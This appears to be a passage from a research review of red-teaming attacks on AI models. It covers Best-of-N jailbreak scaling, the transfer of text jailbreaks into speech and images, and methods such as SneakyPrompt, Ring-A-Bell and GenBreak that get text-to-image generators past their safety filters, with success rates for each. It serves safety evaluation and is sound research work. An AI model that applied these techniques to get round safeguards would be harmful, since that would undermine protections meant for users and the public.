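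This example takes its starting figures from averages over the full run, so it is more accurate than the real forecasts were. When Hughes and colleagues used only the first 1,000 samples, their forecast for GPT-4o was off by 5.0 points. The average error across all models was 4.4 points in text, 6.3 in images and 2.5 in speech, or 4.6 overall. The forecasts were usually too low for the models that were easiest to break, partly because the calculation assumed that any request that failed throughout the short run would never succeed.

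### Where the power law comes from

For a single request with a fixed chance p of success per try, the chance that all N tries fail is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls exponentially rather than as a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this for individual requests in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They showed that the power law appears only in the average across requests, when the test set contains enough requests with very small p.

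An invented test set of four requests shows how this works. Suppose their chances of success per try are 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%:

| Samples per request | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 91% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.99% |

Each tenfold increase in N, up to 10,000, breaks roughly one more request, so the average rises slowly even though each request breaks quickly once N is large enough. The exponent b therefore depends on how many very hard requests the test set contains, as well as on the model and the attack. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues suggest that power laws may be common partly because researchers design benchmarks with a wide spread of difficulty.

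This explanation also leads to better forecasts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated how success probabilities vary across requests by fitting a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. From 100 tries per request, they predicted success rates at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Using each request's observed success rate as its true probability gave an error of 12 percentage points, because a request with no successes in 100 tries then has an estimated probability of zero.

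### Evidence against a fixed exponent

A Beta distribution still implies a fixed exponent when N is large. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that there isn't one. The paper adapts a "trap model" from the physics of glass, in which a system has to cross a barrier to leave its current state. For each request and variation, the probability of a harmful answer is

p = e^(−α − η/T),

where α is the request's basic resistance, η is the extra resistance that this particular variation meets, and T is the sampling temperature. The model assumes that α follows a bell curve across requests. Extremely hard requests are then rarer than a power law requires, so the failure rate falls faster and faster as N grows.

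Biroli tested this on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The main comparison with a power law used two of them, both Qwen models, with up to 10,000 variations of each of 400 requests. The local exponent, which measures how steeply the failure rate falls at a given N, rose from about 0.1 at two samples to above 2 within the first thousand. Some of the early rise would also appear under the older law, because the failure rate barely changes while most requests remain unbroken. But under that law the exponent would level off at b, which was below 0.5 for every commercial model that Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues fitted.

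Other researchers had reported that the power law becomes an exponential at large N. Biroli attributes this to the limited size of the test set. In the four-request example, only the hardest request still matters after 10,000 samples, and the chance that every sample fails on it falls exponentially. A larger test set would contain harder requests and delay the change. When Biroli repeated the analysis on random subsets of the 400 requests, the exponential phase began later for larger subsets.

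When fitted to the first 100 variations, the trap model also predicted the share of unbroken requests at larger N more accurately, to within a factor of about 1.2. Feng and colleagues' method was off by factors of about 1.7 and 2 on the two Qwen models.

These results may not carry over to commercial systems, because most of the experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which requires white-box access. A smaller test with altered characters did show the same structure. The main automated judge was also very lenient, and human reviewers agreed with only 14% of the successes it reported on one model. The exponent still drifted upward under a stricter judge, whose verdicts reviewers confirmed 79% of the time.

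The power law is a reasonable guide to risk at budgets up to ten times larger. Beyond that, it may underestimate the risk if the attack's failure rate keeps falling faster than the law predicts, as Biroli found.

### Newer models and defences

Random text variation still worked on some models from 2025. Feng and colleagues used 1,000 samples per request on GPT-4.1-mini and measured a success rate of 89% or 93%, depending on the judge. They also found that the number of attempts can change which attack does better. A model trained to write adversarial suffixes beat random variation on the first try, but random variation overtook it by the fifteenth.

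In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the original text method with 100 samples per request on three open models. It succeeded on 89% of requests on Llama-3.1-8B, 92% on Qwen2.5-7B and 62% on Gemma-2-9B. With a defence called SAGE, which has the model assess each request before answering, the rates fell to 3%, 0% and 0%.

The defence was weaker than it appears from these figures. The researchers replaced the character noise with a fixed template that presents the request as a code-completion task, and again sampled 100 answers. This got past the defence on 67%, 22% and 15% of requests for the same three models, although only 24%, 8% and 1% produced specific, usable details. The character noise had not produced the kind of input that this defence handles badly.

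The researchers initially ran the same experiment with the fixed template and a target set to temperature zero, an easy mistake to make when transferring the method. Neither the input nor the answer varied much, so their 100 samples were close to one attempt repeated 100 times. They recommend counting the distinct responses to each request, a simple check for any harness that relies on repeated sampling.

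Evidence on stronger models comes mostly from related attacks. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 12% of the time on one try and 44% with the maximum number of queries. The success rate of GCG suffixes on the same model rose only from 1.3% to 2%, so repetition helps some attacks far more than others.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested fixed ways of disguising text, with roughly 50,000 attempts on each model. The disguises succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. These rates are per attempt, so they aren't comparable with the per-request rates above. If every request had the same 0.17% chance on each independent try, about 82% of requests would succeed at least once in 1,000 tries. But the successes may come from a few easy requests, in which case that share could be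 far lower. Estimating the risk from a persistent attacker therefore requires the number of successes for each request.

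## Converting text attacks into speech and pictures

Best-of-N needs a new set of random changes for each type of input. An attacker can avoid that work by running the whole search in text and converting the result. A text-to-speech program reads the prompt aloud, or a short script renders it as text in an image. Researchers have developed far more attacks for text than for speech or images, so a team testing a speech assistant can reuse all of the text attacks if the prompts still work after conversion.

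Most published tests convert only the finished prompt, so they measure prompt transfer from one modality to another. A harness could instead convert every candidate prompt during the search and score the target's response to the converted version. This takes more compute, but it lets the search correct for whatever the conversion damages.

### Who would convert an attack

Converting a text attack matters when the attacker can reach the target only through sound or pictures. An attacker who can type to the target has little reason to speak to it if typed attacks work better. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa mostly take speech, so the attacker has to search on a substitute model that accepts text. The resulting prompt then has to work on a different model and in a different modality. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) examines an extreme version of this threat, in which the attacker uses open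 text models as substitutes and delivers the attack as near-ultrasonic sound that people can't hear. Its targets include commercial models with voice input, such as Grok-4.

Text in an image can get past a filter that checks only typed input. It can also attack a model without the user's knowledge, for example when a browsing agent views a web page or a robot's camera captures a sign.

### Text methods against speech methods

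In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared text attacks converted into speech with attacks designed for speech. They tested both on five omni-models, which process text and audio in a single network, using 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench, a public test set.

In all three text methods, a language model rewrites the request. PAP (persuasive adversarial prompts) uses persuasion techniques from social science. AutoDAN-Turbo saves the strategies it discovers in a library and uses them for later requests. ReNeLLM rewords the request and nests it inside another task, such as completing a piece of code. PAP could generate up to 25 prompts per request, and the other two methods had up to 20 rounds per request.

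The four speech methods are simpler. SSJ removes a harmful word from a typed prompt and spells it aloud. The Dialogue Attack spreads the request across a spoken conversation between two people and adds a typed instruction. VoiceJailbreak places the request in one of three short spoken stories. Speech Editing makes ten versions of a recording with different accents, speeds and background noise.

A scorer called StrongReject rated each answer from 0 to 1 by how specifically and convincingly it complied. These are the averages over the five models:

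| Method | Typed | With speech |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| PAP | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| SSJ | – | 0.62 |
| Dialogue Attack | – | 0.62 |
| VoiceJailbreak | – | 0.24 |
| Speech Editing | – | 0.23 |

With these scores instead of success rates, PAP's recovered share is (0.70 − 0.05) / (0.62 − 0.05), or 1.14. PAP, the reused text method, did better than the best specialised attackers in the comparison.

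That figure probably makes PAP look stronger than it is. Chen and colleagues left out white-box speech attacks, which use gradients to alter the sound itself. PAP could also try many prompts in text before conversion, while SSJ and the Dialogue Attack built one input per request using a fixed procedure.

The average also obscures how poorly PAP did on InteractiveOmni, where its score fell from 0.83 in text to 0.35 in speech. The recovered share on that model is only 0.43. The Dialogue Attack scored 0.69 and SSJ 0.63. Both of these methods include typed text, which may explain their higher scores, since VoiceJailbreak uses only speech and scored 0.36, about the same as PAP.

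To imitate an attacker who can only speak, Chen and colleagues searched on Qwen3-Omni, kept the prompts that scored at least 0.75 there, and played them to the other four models. PAP averaged 0.71, AutoDAN-Turbo 0.58 and ReNeLLM 0.48. The two speech-only methods, run directly on the same four models, averaged 0.27 and 0.21. This comparison favours the converted prompts because they had already succeeded on one model, whereas the speech methods had to attempt every request. PAP's results show this selection effect, since its transferred prompts averaged 0.71 and the spoken prompts it found directly on those four models averaged 0.67. But selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 0.71 and 0.27, because the gap is so large.

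### A limit on how much an attack can lose

Developers train omni-models to represent a spoken sentence much like the same sentence in text. Chen and colleagues argue that this similarity makes text attacks work in speech. They call the effect the alignment curse, where "alignment" means the match between modalities.

Their argument uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Let z be the model's internal representation of an input in its middle or late layers. The divergence is the average, over representations of spoken prompts, of

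log [p(z | speech) / p(z | text)].

It is zero if speech and text produce the same distribution. If it is at most d, then

|P(unsafe | speech) − P(unsafe | text)| ≤ √(d/2).

To prove this, let f(z) be the probability of an unsafe answer given the representation z. The same later layers process speech and text, so f is the same for both, and the two unsafe-output probabilities are averages of f over different distributions. Since f lies between 0 and 1, these averages differ by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of representations. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by √(d/2).

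Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the bound gives no information once d reaches 2. Chen and colleagues estimated d for two models, and the results can be set beside the drop in score from text to speech:

| Model and method | Estimated d | Largest difference allowed | Observed drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, PAP | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
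| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, ReNeLLM | 3.33 | No limit | 0.26 |
| InteractiveOmni, PAP | 3.40 | No limit | 0.48 |
| InteractiveOmni, AutoDAN-Turbo | 3.13 | No limit | 0.61 |
| InteractiveOmni, ReNeLLM | 3.37 | No limit | 0.47 |

The observed drops fit within the bound where it applies. They test the bound only approximately, because it concerns the probability of an unsafe answer, while the scores also grade how specific and convincing the answer is. The estimates of d may also be too low. Chen and colleagues obtained them by compressing the representations of spoken and typed prompts to 15 dimensions, then training a classifier to tell the two apart. Compression can only preserve or reduce the difference between two distributions.

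The divergence only partly predicts transfer. It separates the model on which PAP and AutoDAN-Turbo transferred well from the one on which nothing did. But on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, ReNeLLM lost about as much as AutoDAN-Turbo, although its divergence was 15 times larger, and on InteractiveOmni, the biggest drop came with the smallest divergence. This doesn't contradict the theory, under which a small divergence is sufficient for transfer but not necessary.

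### What gets lost in speech

ReNeLLM's prompts depend on formatting. A code-completion prompt uses brackets, comment markers, line breaks and indentation to mark the text the model should fill in. A text-to-speech program may skip the symbols or read their names aloud, and it cannot pronounce indentation. The model then receives a loose description of code and may explain it instead of completing it. PAP's prompts are ordinary persuasive prose, which loses little when read aloud.

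The damage had less effect on newer models. ReNeLLM's score fell by 0.14 on Qwen3-Omni and 0.11 on GPT-4o-audio, but by 0.33 on the small Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. Chen and colleagues suggest that the newer models understand speech well enough to recover the meaning.

The refusal counts support this explanation. All three text methods avoided stock refusal phrases about 94% of the time in speech, nearly as often as in text. The models mostly answered, but their answers were less harmful. Even on InteractiveOmni, PAP avoided such phrases 96% of the time. A low score there may mean the model misunderstood the speech rather than that it was safer, and a better speech encoder could make the same attack work.

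The same bound shows that safe behaviour can also carry over from text to speech. If a model answers typed requests unsafely with probability at most ε, it answers the spoken versions unsafely with probability at most ε + √(d/2). This guarantee doesn't cover attacks that alter the sound to push the speech representation away from the text one. All five models refused most plain requests in both forms.

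### More evidence from speech models

*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 audio models on 246 harmful requests. Plain spoken requests succeeded 21.5% of the time, spoken PAP prompts 90.4%, and AdvWave, the most successful speech attack, 96.2%. The recovered share, which is PAP's gain over plain requests divided by AdvWave's, is (90.4 − 21.5) / (96.2 − 21.5), or 0.92. PAP had 40 versions of each request and needed only one to work, so some of its gain may come from repeated attempts.

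Peng and colleagues used the black-box version of AdvWave in their main comparison because it worked better than the white-box version, which uses gradients. In the black-box version, GPT-4o refines the wording of the request for 30 rounds, so the strongest speech attack in the benchmark was largely a text search. The lack of white-box attacks in *The Alignment Curse* therefore seems less important, though a stronger gradient attack could still change that assessment.

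The other three text methods gained much less in speech. DAN, which inserts the request into a ready-made jailbreak template, reached 42.3%, about twice the rate for plain spoken requests. DI, another template method, and ICA, which puts examples of harmful answers before the request, gained little, reaching 21.8% and 22.8%. With three examples, ICA's recordings averaged 330 seconds, often more than the models could process at once.

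JALMBench also contains the clearest evidence that safety behaviour on text doesn't always carry over to speech. LLaMA-Omni complied with 9.6% of plain harmful requests when they were typed and 58.9% when they were spoken. In its last layer, the representations of harmful and harmless spoken requests formed a single cluster. Qwen2-Audio kept harmful and harmless requests separate, and complied with 6.9% of typed harmful requests and 7.3% of spoken ones. GLM-4-Voice, which converts speech into discrete tokens and processes them alongside text tokens, complied with 18.7% of typed requests and 19.5% of spoken ones (the paper elsewhere gives 26.4% for spoken requests). Peng and colleagues favour discrete tokens for this reason, but Qwen2-Audio did equally well without them.

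A third comparison gives a lower recovered share. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, tested ten open models that received only audio. Plain requests succeeded 7.1% of the time. When a language model first rewrote the request as part of a story, the rate was 37.6%. A Best-of-N attack that varied the speaker's language, accent, emotion, age and speed reached 45.8%. If Best-of-N is treated as the specialised attacker, the spoken story recovered 0.79 of its gain over plain requests, even though Best-of-N needed only one of its many candidates to succeed.

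The three recovered shares (1.14, 0.92 and 0.79) come from different models, scorers and budgets, so their average would mean little. But in each case, a good text method achieved most of what the best available speech method did.

The way a prompt is spoken can make an attack more effective than the text alone. In *Now You Hear Me* (2026), a story-style attack spoken with a chosen delivery succeeded 66.67% of the time against GPT-4o Realtime on JailbreakBench, compared with 40.00% for the typed version. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the spoken version did slightly worse than the typed one, at 70.33% compared with 76.67%.

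Simple sound effects can matter even more. *Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025), a study by the security vendor Enkrypt AI, tested GPT-4o-audio with spoken technical questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Unaltered speech succeeded on 25% of the questions, and adding an echo raised this to 74%. A team that tests only clean recordings of text attacks would miss this weakness.

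### Attacks written in images

The same approach works less reliably in images. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, took 1,000 finished text attacks and drew each as black writing on a white background. A short typed message told the model to follow the instructions in the image. The image column gives the best result from twelve font sizes:

| Target | Typed attack | Attack in an image |
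|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% |

The result also depended on the search method that produced the text. On GPT-4o, the success rate of GCG attacks fell from 76.4% to 4.9% after conversion, while that of attacks from TAP, another text search method, fell from 71.2% to 38.4%. GCG's strings of odd tokens seem to work only when transmitted exactly, which fits ReNeLLM's poor results in speech. But the success rate of the same GCG attacks did not fall on Qwen3-VL, so the conversion alone doesn't explain the drop.

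Balakrishnan and colleagues tested whether similarity between text and image matters by measuring the distance between each image and its text with two embedding models, which turn text and images into comparable vectors. Across font sizes, attacks succeeded more often when the distance was smaller, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93. Legibility probably accounts for much of this, since images with writing 6 pixels high were both hard to read and far from their text. The pattern did not hold across attack methods, where GCG images were closer to their text than TAP images were but lost far more of their effect on GPT-4o.

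In a follow-up, *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) changed the distance directly. They took 50 attacks that worked as text but failed as degraded images, and altered the pixels to bring each image closer to its text. With very small writing, GPT-4o failed to read 10 of the images, down from 35, but its refusals rose from 10 to 28 and only one attack succeeded. On heavily blurred images, Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate fell enough for 28% of the attacks to succeed, up from none. Making an image more like text can therefore restore the attack, the refusal or both, much as expected from the argument about speech.

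Safety training on text seems to work on words that a model reads in an image. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models images with a neutral request to list the steps of the activity in each one. The models refused 61% to 100% of the time when the image contained a harmful request in writing, but 10% to 93% when it depicted the harmful activity. The researchers also found about 88 neurons per model that drive refusals of harmful text. Disabling them was the only intervention that consistently reduced refusals across all types of image.

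Two other studies suggest that models often have the ability to refuse harmful images but don't use it. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extracted patterns of internal activity from refusals of harmful text. Adding these patterns while the model processed risky combinations of image and text made refusal more likely. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) got similar results with images and video, but had to correct for a mismatch between modalities that made models refuse harmless inputs.

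Reports that images defeat safety training often use a baseline other than optimised text attacks. Kumar and colleagues compared images with plain typed requests, which almost never worked. Splitting the key words across several small images raised the success rate on technical weapons questions to as much as 89% on Llama 4 models, while GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V peaked at 17% to 24%. An image can succeed much more often than a plain request and still be a weaker attack than optimised text.

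FigStep, an older method that draws the request as a list in an image, works much better on some models than on others. In *PolyJailbreak*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured success rates of 76% and 85% on two LLaVA models but only 0% to 5% on four commercial models. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of September and October 2026, FigStep reached 17% on GPT-5.6 and 20% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while their own image attack, described earlier, reached about 42% and 47%. FigStep's recovered share is therefore at most about 0.4 on both models, and lower if plain requests sometimes succeed. Because FigStep does no searching, these figures measure the effect of conversion alone.

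### Searching text and images together

PolyJailbreak searches over both inputs at once. A reinforcement learning procedure chooses from a library of ways to change the text, change the image and add persuasion, and it revises its choices after each response from the target. It has up to 15 steps per request. Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately on eight models, with these average success rates:

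| Input | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.9% |
| Plain request with optimised image | 21.1% |
| Optimised text | 58.6% |
| Optimised text and image | 83.3% |

If the joint attack is treated as the specialised attacker, the text alone recovers on average 0.67 of the joint attack's gain, but this fraction varies widely between models. It is 0.72 on GPT-4o and only 0.25 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the text succeeds 25.5% of the time and the joint attack 97.3%.

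Gemini 2.5 Flash can be attacked without images. FlipAttack, a text-only method that disguises a request with simple transformations, succeeded 96.5% of the time on that model. It also beat the joint search on GPT-4.1, by 90.5% to 86.0%, and on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by 46.0% to 34.5%. It did much worse on the smaller open models, apparently because they couldn't follow the disguised text. The low recovered share on Gemini 2.5 Flash therefore reflects the weakness of PolyJailbreak's text prompts more than the limits of text attacks. A team should try several text methods before building a specialised image attack, because the first one may suit the target badly.

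## Text-to-image filters

A search method developed to attack chatbots can also write prompts for an image generator, but its scorer has to evaluate images instead of text. The search also has to find prompts that get past several safeguards, which can block an attempt at different stages.

### The pipeline as a target

In a typical generator such as Stable Diffusion, a text encoder (often CLIP) turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A diffusion model then starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the embedding, until an image is left.

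Developers can add safeguards in three places. A prompt filter uses a list of forbidden words or a classifier to check the text. Concept removal changes the generator so that it no longer produces certain content, such as nudity, when prompted for it. An image filter checks the finished picture. Stable Diffusion's filter compares the picture's CLIP embedding with those of 17 forbidden concepts and blocks the picture if any is too close.

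An attack succeeds only if the prompt passes the prompt filter, the image passes the image filter, and the image still shows the forbidden content. Suppose 80% of an attacker's prompts pass the prompt filter, half of those produce the forbidden content, and the image filter misses 20% of such images. The attack succeeds 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 8%, of the time. If the image filter lets every harmless image through, a harness that counts any returned image as a success would report 48%.

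### Word substitution scored by the filter and the picture

*SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early automated search for prompts that meet all three conditions. It finds the words in a prompt that are likely to trigger a filter and replaces each with an invented word made from pieces of CLIP's vocabulary. Some invented words don't trigger the filter but have embeddings close enough to the original word's to produce a similar picture.

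A small neural network chooses the pieces, and reinforcement learning updates it after each query. The reward is

r = cos(image, original prompt) if the generator returns a picture,
r = −q / (10Q) if the filter blocks it,

where the cosine measures the similarity of the two CLIP embeddings, q is the number of the current query and Q is the maximum, set to 60. A block on the 30th query therefore costs 0.05. This penalty doesn't depend on how close the prompt came to passing, so the search gets only yes-or-no guidance until a prompt passes. After that, it gets a graded score for the picture.

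On Stable Diffusion, SneakyPrompt got past four of six filters every time and past the hardest, a text classifier, 79% of the time. It succeeded 57% of the time on DALL·E 2, whose filter was secret, with about 24 queries per prompt. Against Stable Diffusion's own filter, brute-force substitution also succeeded every time but took 1,094 queries on average, compared with 9.5 for SneakyPrompt's guided search, so guiding the search mainly reduced the number of queries.

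Yang and colleagues also ran three older attacks, designed to make text classifiers mislabel sentences, against Stable Diffusion's own filter. This is a direct test of method transfer:

| Method | Passed once | Passed again with new random noise | Distance from intended images | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 100% | 69% | 108 | 9.5 |
| TextFooler | 99% | 29% | 149 | 27.6 |
| TextBugger | 100% | 39% | 166 | 41.5 |
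| BAE | 94% | 27% | 159 | 43.3 |

How well the older attacks perform depends on the filter and on what counts as success. If the filter blocks all the original prompts, their recovered shares are 0.94 to 1.00 for passing once, but only 0.39 to 0.56 for passing again. Their images were also further from the intended ones, because their search did not reward keeping the content. Yang and colleagues report that none of the three attacks got through on DALL·E 2, so their recovered share there is zero.

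Some later attacks treat the image filter as a separate search problem. *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (2025) first finds a prompt that passes the text filter, then tries adding harmless visual elements that may mislead the image filter. It favours additions that have earned the most reward. The reward again combines passing the filter with similarity to the intended content. The closest chatbot equivalent would be to request an answer in a form that an output filter misclassifies.

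### Searching in the text encoder's space

Ring-A-Bell, introduced by Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, doesn't query the target at all during the search. It needs only a text encoder similar to the target's. The method starts with N pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain the forbidden concept. If f is the encoder, the average difference

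ĉ = (1/N) Σ [f(prompt with concept) − f(prompt without it)]

gives a direction in the embedding space that represents the concept. Ring-A-Bell adds this direction to the embedding of a chosen prompt P, with a strength η, and searches for a string of tokens P̂ that minimises

‖f(P̂) − (f(P) + ηĉ)‖².

An evolutionary search does this, starting from 200 random strings and running for 3,000 generations. The resulting tokens needn't form readable sentences.

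The method exploits a weakness in concept removal. A developer may teach the generator to ignore the usual words for a concept while other embeddings still lead to it. These are some of the success rates, with one image per prompt:

| Generator and content | Original prompts | Ring-A-Bell | Original prompts, image filter on | Ring-A-Bell, image filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, nudity | 53% | 94% | 7% | 31% |
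| With nudity removed (ESD) | 13% | 36% | 5% | 9% |
| Stable Diffusion, violence | 60% | 96% | 57% | 83% |
| With violence removed (ESD) | 42% | 54% | 39% | 49% |

Hsu and colleagues tested several removal methods, including ESD. The image filter stopped most of the nudity but little of the violence, so a single success rate for "harmful images" would depend heavily on the mix of content. The success rate for nudity on ESD rose from 36% to 56% when a prompt counted as a success if any of three Ring-A-Bell settings worked, but the original prompts had only one try each.

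The evolutionary search in Ring-A-Bell is general, and Hsu and colleagues could replace it with PeZ, an existing gradient-based method for optimising prompts. PeZ matched or beat it on four of eight generators for nudity but did worse on all eight for violence. Ring-A-Bell's objective is specialised because it relies on a separate text encoder that the attacker can copy and whose output steers the picture. An attacker can find a similar direction inside an open chatbot, but a commercial chatbot seldom has a public component with the same role.

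Ring-A-Bell's objective also has no term for the prompt filter. On Midjourney and DALL·E 2, nearly all its nudity prompts failed until the researchers changed the sensitive words. In a later test described below, its prompts passed a keyword filter less often than the original requests did, and they never passed a text classifier.

Partly for this reason, many newer attacks have a language model write fluent prompts. *Reason2Attack* (2025) contrasts this approach with searches for invented words. *AutoPrompt* (2025) found that its model-written suffixes looked far more like ordinary text than the prompts from earlier attacks. Fluent prompts make image-generator attacks more similar to chatbot attacks such as PAIR.

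### Training a language model to attack image generators

*GenBreak* (2025), presented at CVPR 2026, trains a small language model, a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, to write attack prompts. The model first learns from examples of harmful image prompts and of successful attacks, then improves through reinforcement learning against an image generator protected by two text classifiers and an image filter.

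GenBreak rewards the attacker for producing pictures that a group of image classifiers scores as harmful, for passing the filters, and for avoiding a list of sensitive words. It multiplies the harmfulness and filter signals, so a harmless prompt earns little for passing. Other terms reward variety in the wording, meaning and pictures. The attacker learned to increase its variety score by scattering punctuation through its prompts, so GenBreak also penalizes that.

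They compared GenBreak with other methods on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. A success here means that the prompt and picture pass all three filters and the picture scores above 0.5 for harmfulness:

| Method | Built for | Nudity | Violence | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRT | Language models | 25.2% | 1.4% | 86.7% |
| SneakyPrompt | Image generators | 7.8% | – | – |
| PGJ | Image generators | 5.0% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
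| ART | Image generators | 0.8% | 8.0% | 4.6% |
| GenBreak | Image generators | 80.7% | 89.5% | 95.0% |

SneakyPrompt's 7.8% is far below its results in 2023. Stable Diffusion 3 rarely draws nudity without explicit words, and the target had three filters instead of one. SneakyPrompt's prompts often needed several attempts to produce a harmful picture, so generating only one picture per prompt put it at a disadvantage.

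Plain reinforcement learning, without the rewards for variety, reached 99% on hate, compared with GenBreak's 95%. But its prompts were almost identical, scoring 0.009 for variety on a scale from 0 to 1, so they exposed about one weakness. A developer who wants to fix a generator would learn more from GenBreak's prompts, despite their lower rate.

The researchers then tried prompts found on open models against commercial services, once each. On Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5, GenBreak's nudity prompts produced harmful images more often than prompts from the other methods, according to a judge not used in training. The researchers attribute this to the prompts' reliability, since nearly all of them had produced harmful images on the open models. They also warn that prompt wording alone may not be enough to get past stronger commercial image filters.

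The trained attacker is less reusable because each combination of generator and type of harm needs its own reinforcement learning run. Each run takes about 60 hours on one high-end GPU. In *JANUS*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) criticise how much computation attackers trained this way require and propose a method that needs less.

### Chatbot methods on image generators

Few controlled comparisons test a chatbot method and an image-specific method on the same image generator. The table above provides one, though without a no-attack rate. Curiosity-driven red teaming (CRT) is a reinforcement learning method for language models that rewards new kinds of successful attack. *GenBreak* tested CRT with the same small attacking model and learning algorithm as its own method.

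CRT's recovered share is at most 0.31 for nudity, 0.02 for violence and 0.91 for hate. CRT learned to produce violent pictures, which averaged 0.92 for harmfulness, but the filters caught almost all of them, as one would expect from a search that had little reason to avoid the filters. GenBreak succeeded without using a listed sensitive word 78% to 89% of the time, and CRT never did. This comparison favours GenBreak because its reward used the same list.

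The comparison was also slightly unequal, because GenBreak's attacker had already learned from successful attacks on an older Stable Diffusion model with the same filters. The conclusion depends heavily on which specialised attacker is used for comparison. CRT, the chatbot method, beat SneakyPrompt, PGJ and ART on nudity, so a team that had compared it only with those three would have concluded that it transferred perfectly.

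Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models*, did measure the no-attack rate. They adapted AdvPrompter, which trains one language model to jailbreak another by fine-tuning it on its own successful prompts. The only change to the scorer was that CLIP now compared the picture with the original request. The figures are averages over three sets of 100 sexual prompts, and the recovered share treats SneakyPrompt as the specialised attacker:

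| Filter | No attack | Untrained rewriter | AdvPrompter training | SneakyPrompt | AdvPrompter's recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 29% | 84% | 85% | 100% | 0.79 |
| Text classifier | 13% | 25% | 21% | 62% | 0.16 |
| Image classifier | 36% | 69% | 64% | 99% | 0.44 |

The "untrained rewriter" is an ordinary language model, Mistral-7B, instructed to rephrase the request without sensitive words. AdvPrompter's training barely improved results against the keyword list and slightly worsened them against the two classifiers. Only the language model's general ability to paraphrase transferred, which is enough to get past a keyword list.

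Trained language models can still do well against this target, despite the poor result. Jiang and colleagues also trained the same model on pairs of better and worse prompts, using a standard technique called direct preference optimisation. This version passed the three filters 99%, 75% and 76% of the time. Against the text classifier it beat SneakyPrompt, with a recovered share of 1.27. The improvement came from a general training technique rather than from any knowledge of images.

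These rates count how often the filter let something through, whether or not the picture showed the forbidden content. They also reflect different budgets, since the trained attackers had one try per request after learning from tens of thousands of earlier attempts, while SneakyPrompt needed no such training but averaged between 2 and 11 queries per request. The two kinds of search work well together, as starting SneakyPrompt from the preference-trained model's prompts raised its average rate against the text classifier from 62% to 97%.

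For generators with concepts removed, Jiang and colleagues measured the average CLIP similarity between each picture and its request. AdvPrompter's training recovered about 0.22 of SneakyPrompt's gain in similarity on the SafeGen model. On MACE, its pictures were slightly less similar to the requests than pictures generated without an attack, so the recovered share was −0.18. SneakyPrompt has an advantage on this measure because its search directly optimises CLIP similarity.

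### One feedback loop for pictures and text

Tests in the other direction are even scarcer. The clearest is *FLIRT*, by Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2023), which uses the same feedback loop on both kinds of target. A language model with fixed weights is given a few example prompts and writes another in the same style. The target responds, and classifiers score the response. If the new prompt scores better than the weakest example, it replaces that example. The loop runs for 1,000 rounds.

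Mehrabi and colleagues designed the loop mainly for Stable Diffusion. To attack a language model, they replaced the two image classifiers with one that detects toxic text and wrote new starting examples. They compared it in both settings with stochastic few-shot (SFS), an older method for language models that writes a large batch of prompts and uses some of the best as examples for a second batch:

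| Target | SFS | FLIRT |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 33.6% | 85.2% |
| Stable Diffusion, strongest safety setting | 14.1% | 41.0% |
| GPT-Neo, a language model | 9.9% | 50.9% |

On the two image generators, SFS achieved at most 39% and 34% of FLIRT's gain. Its share was even lower on a language model, the kind of target it was built for, so the low shares on images reflect a weak method more than the difficulty of transferring it to images. FLIRT transferred well to text, where it beat SFS by a wide margin.

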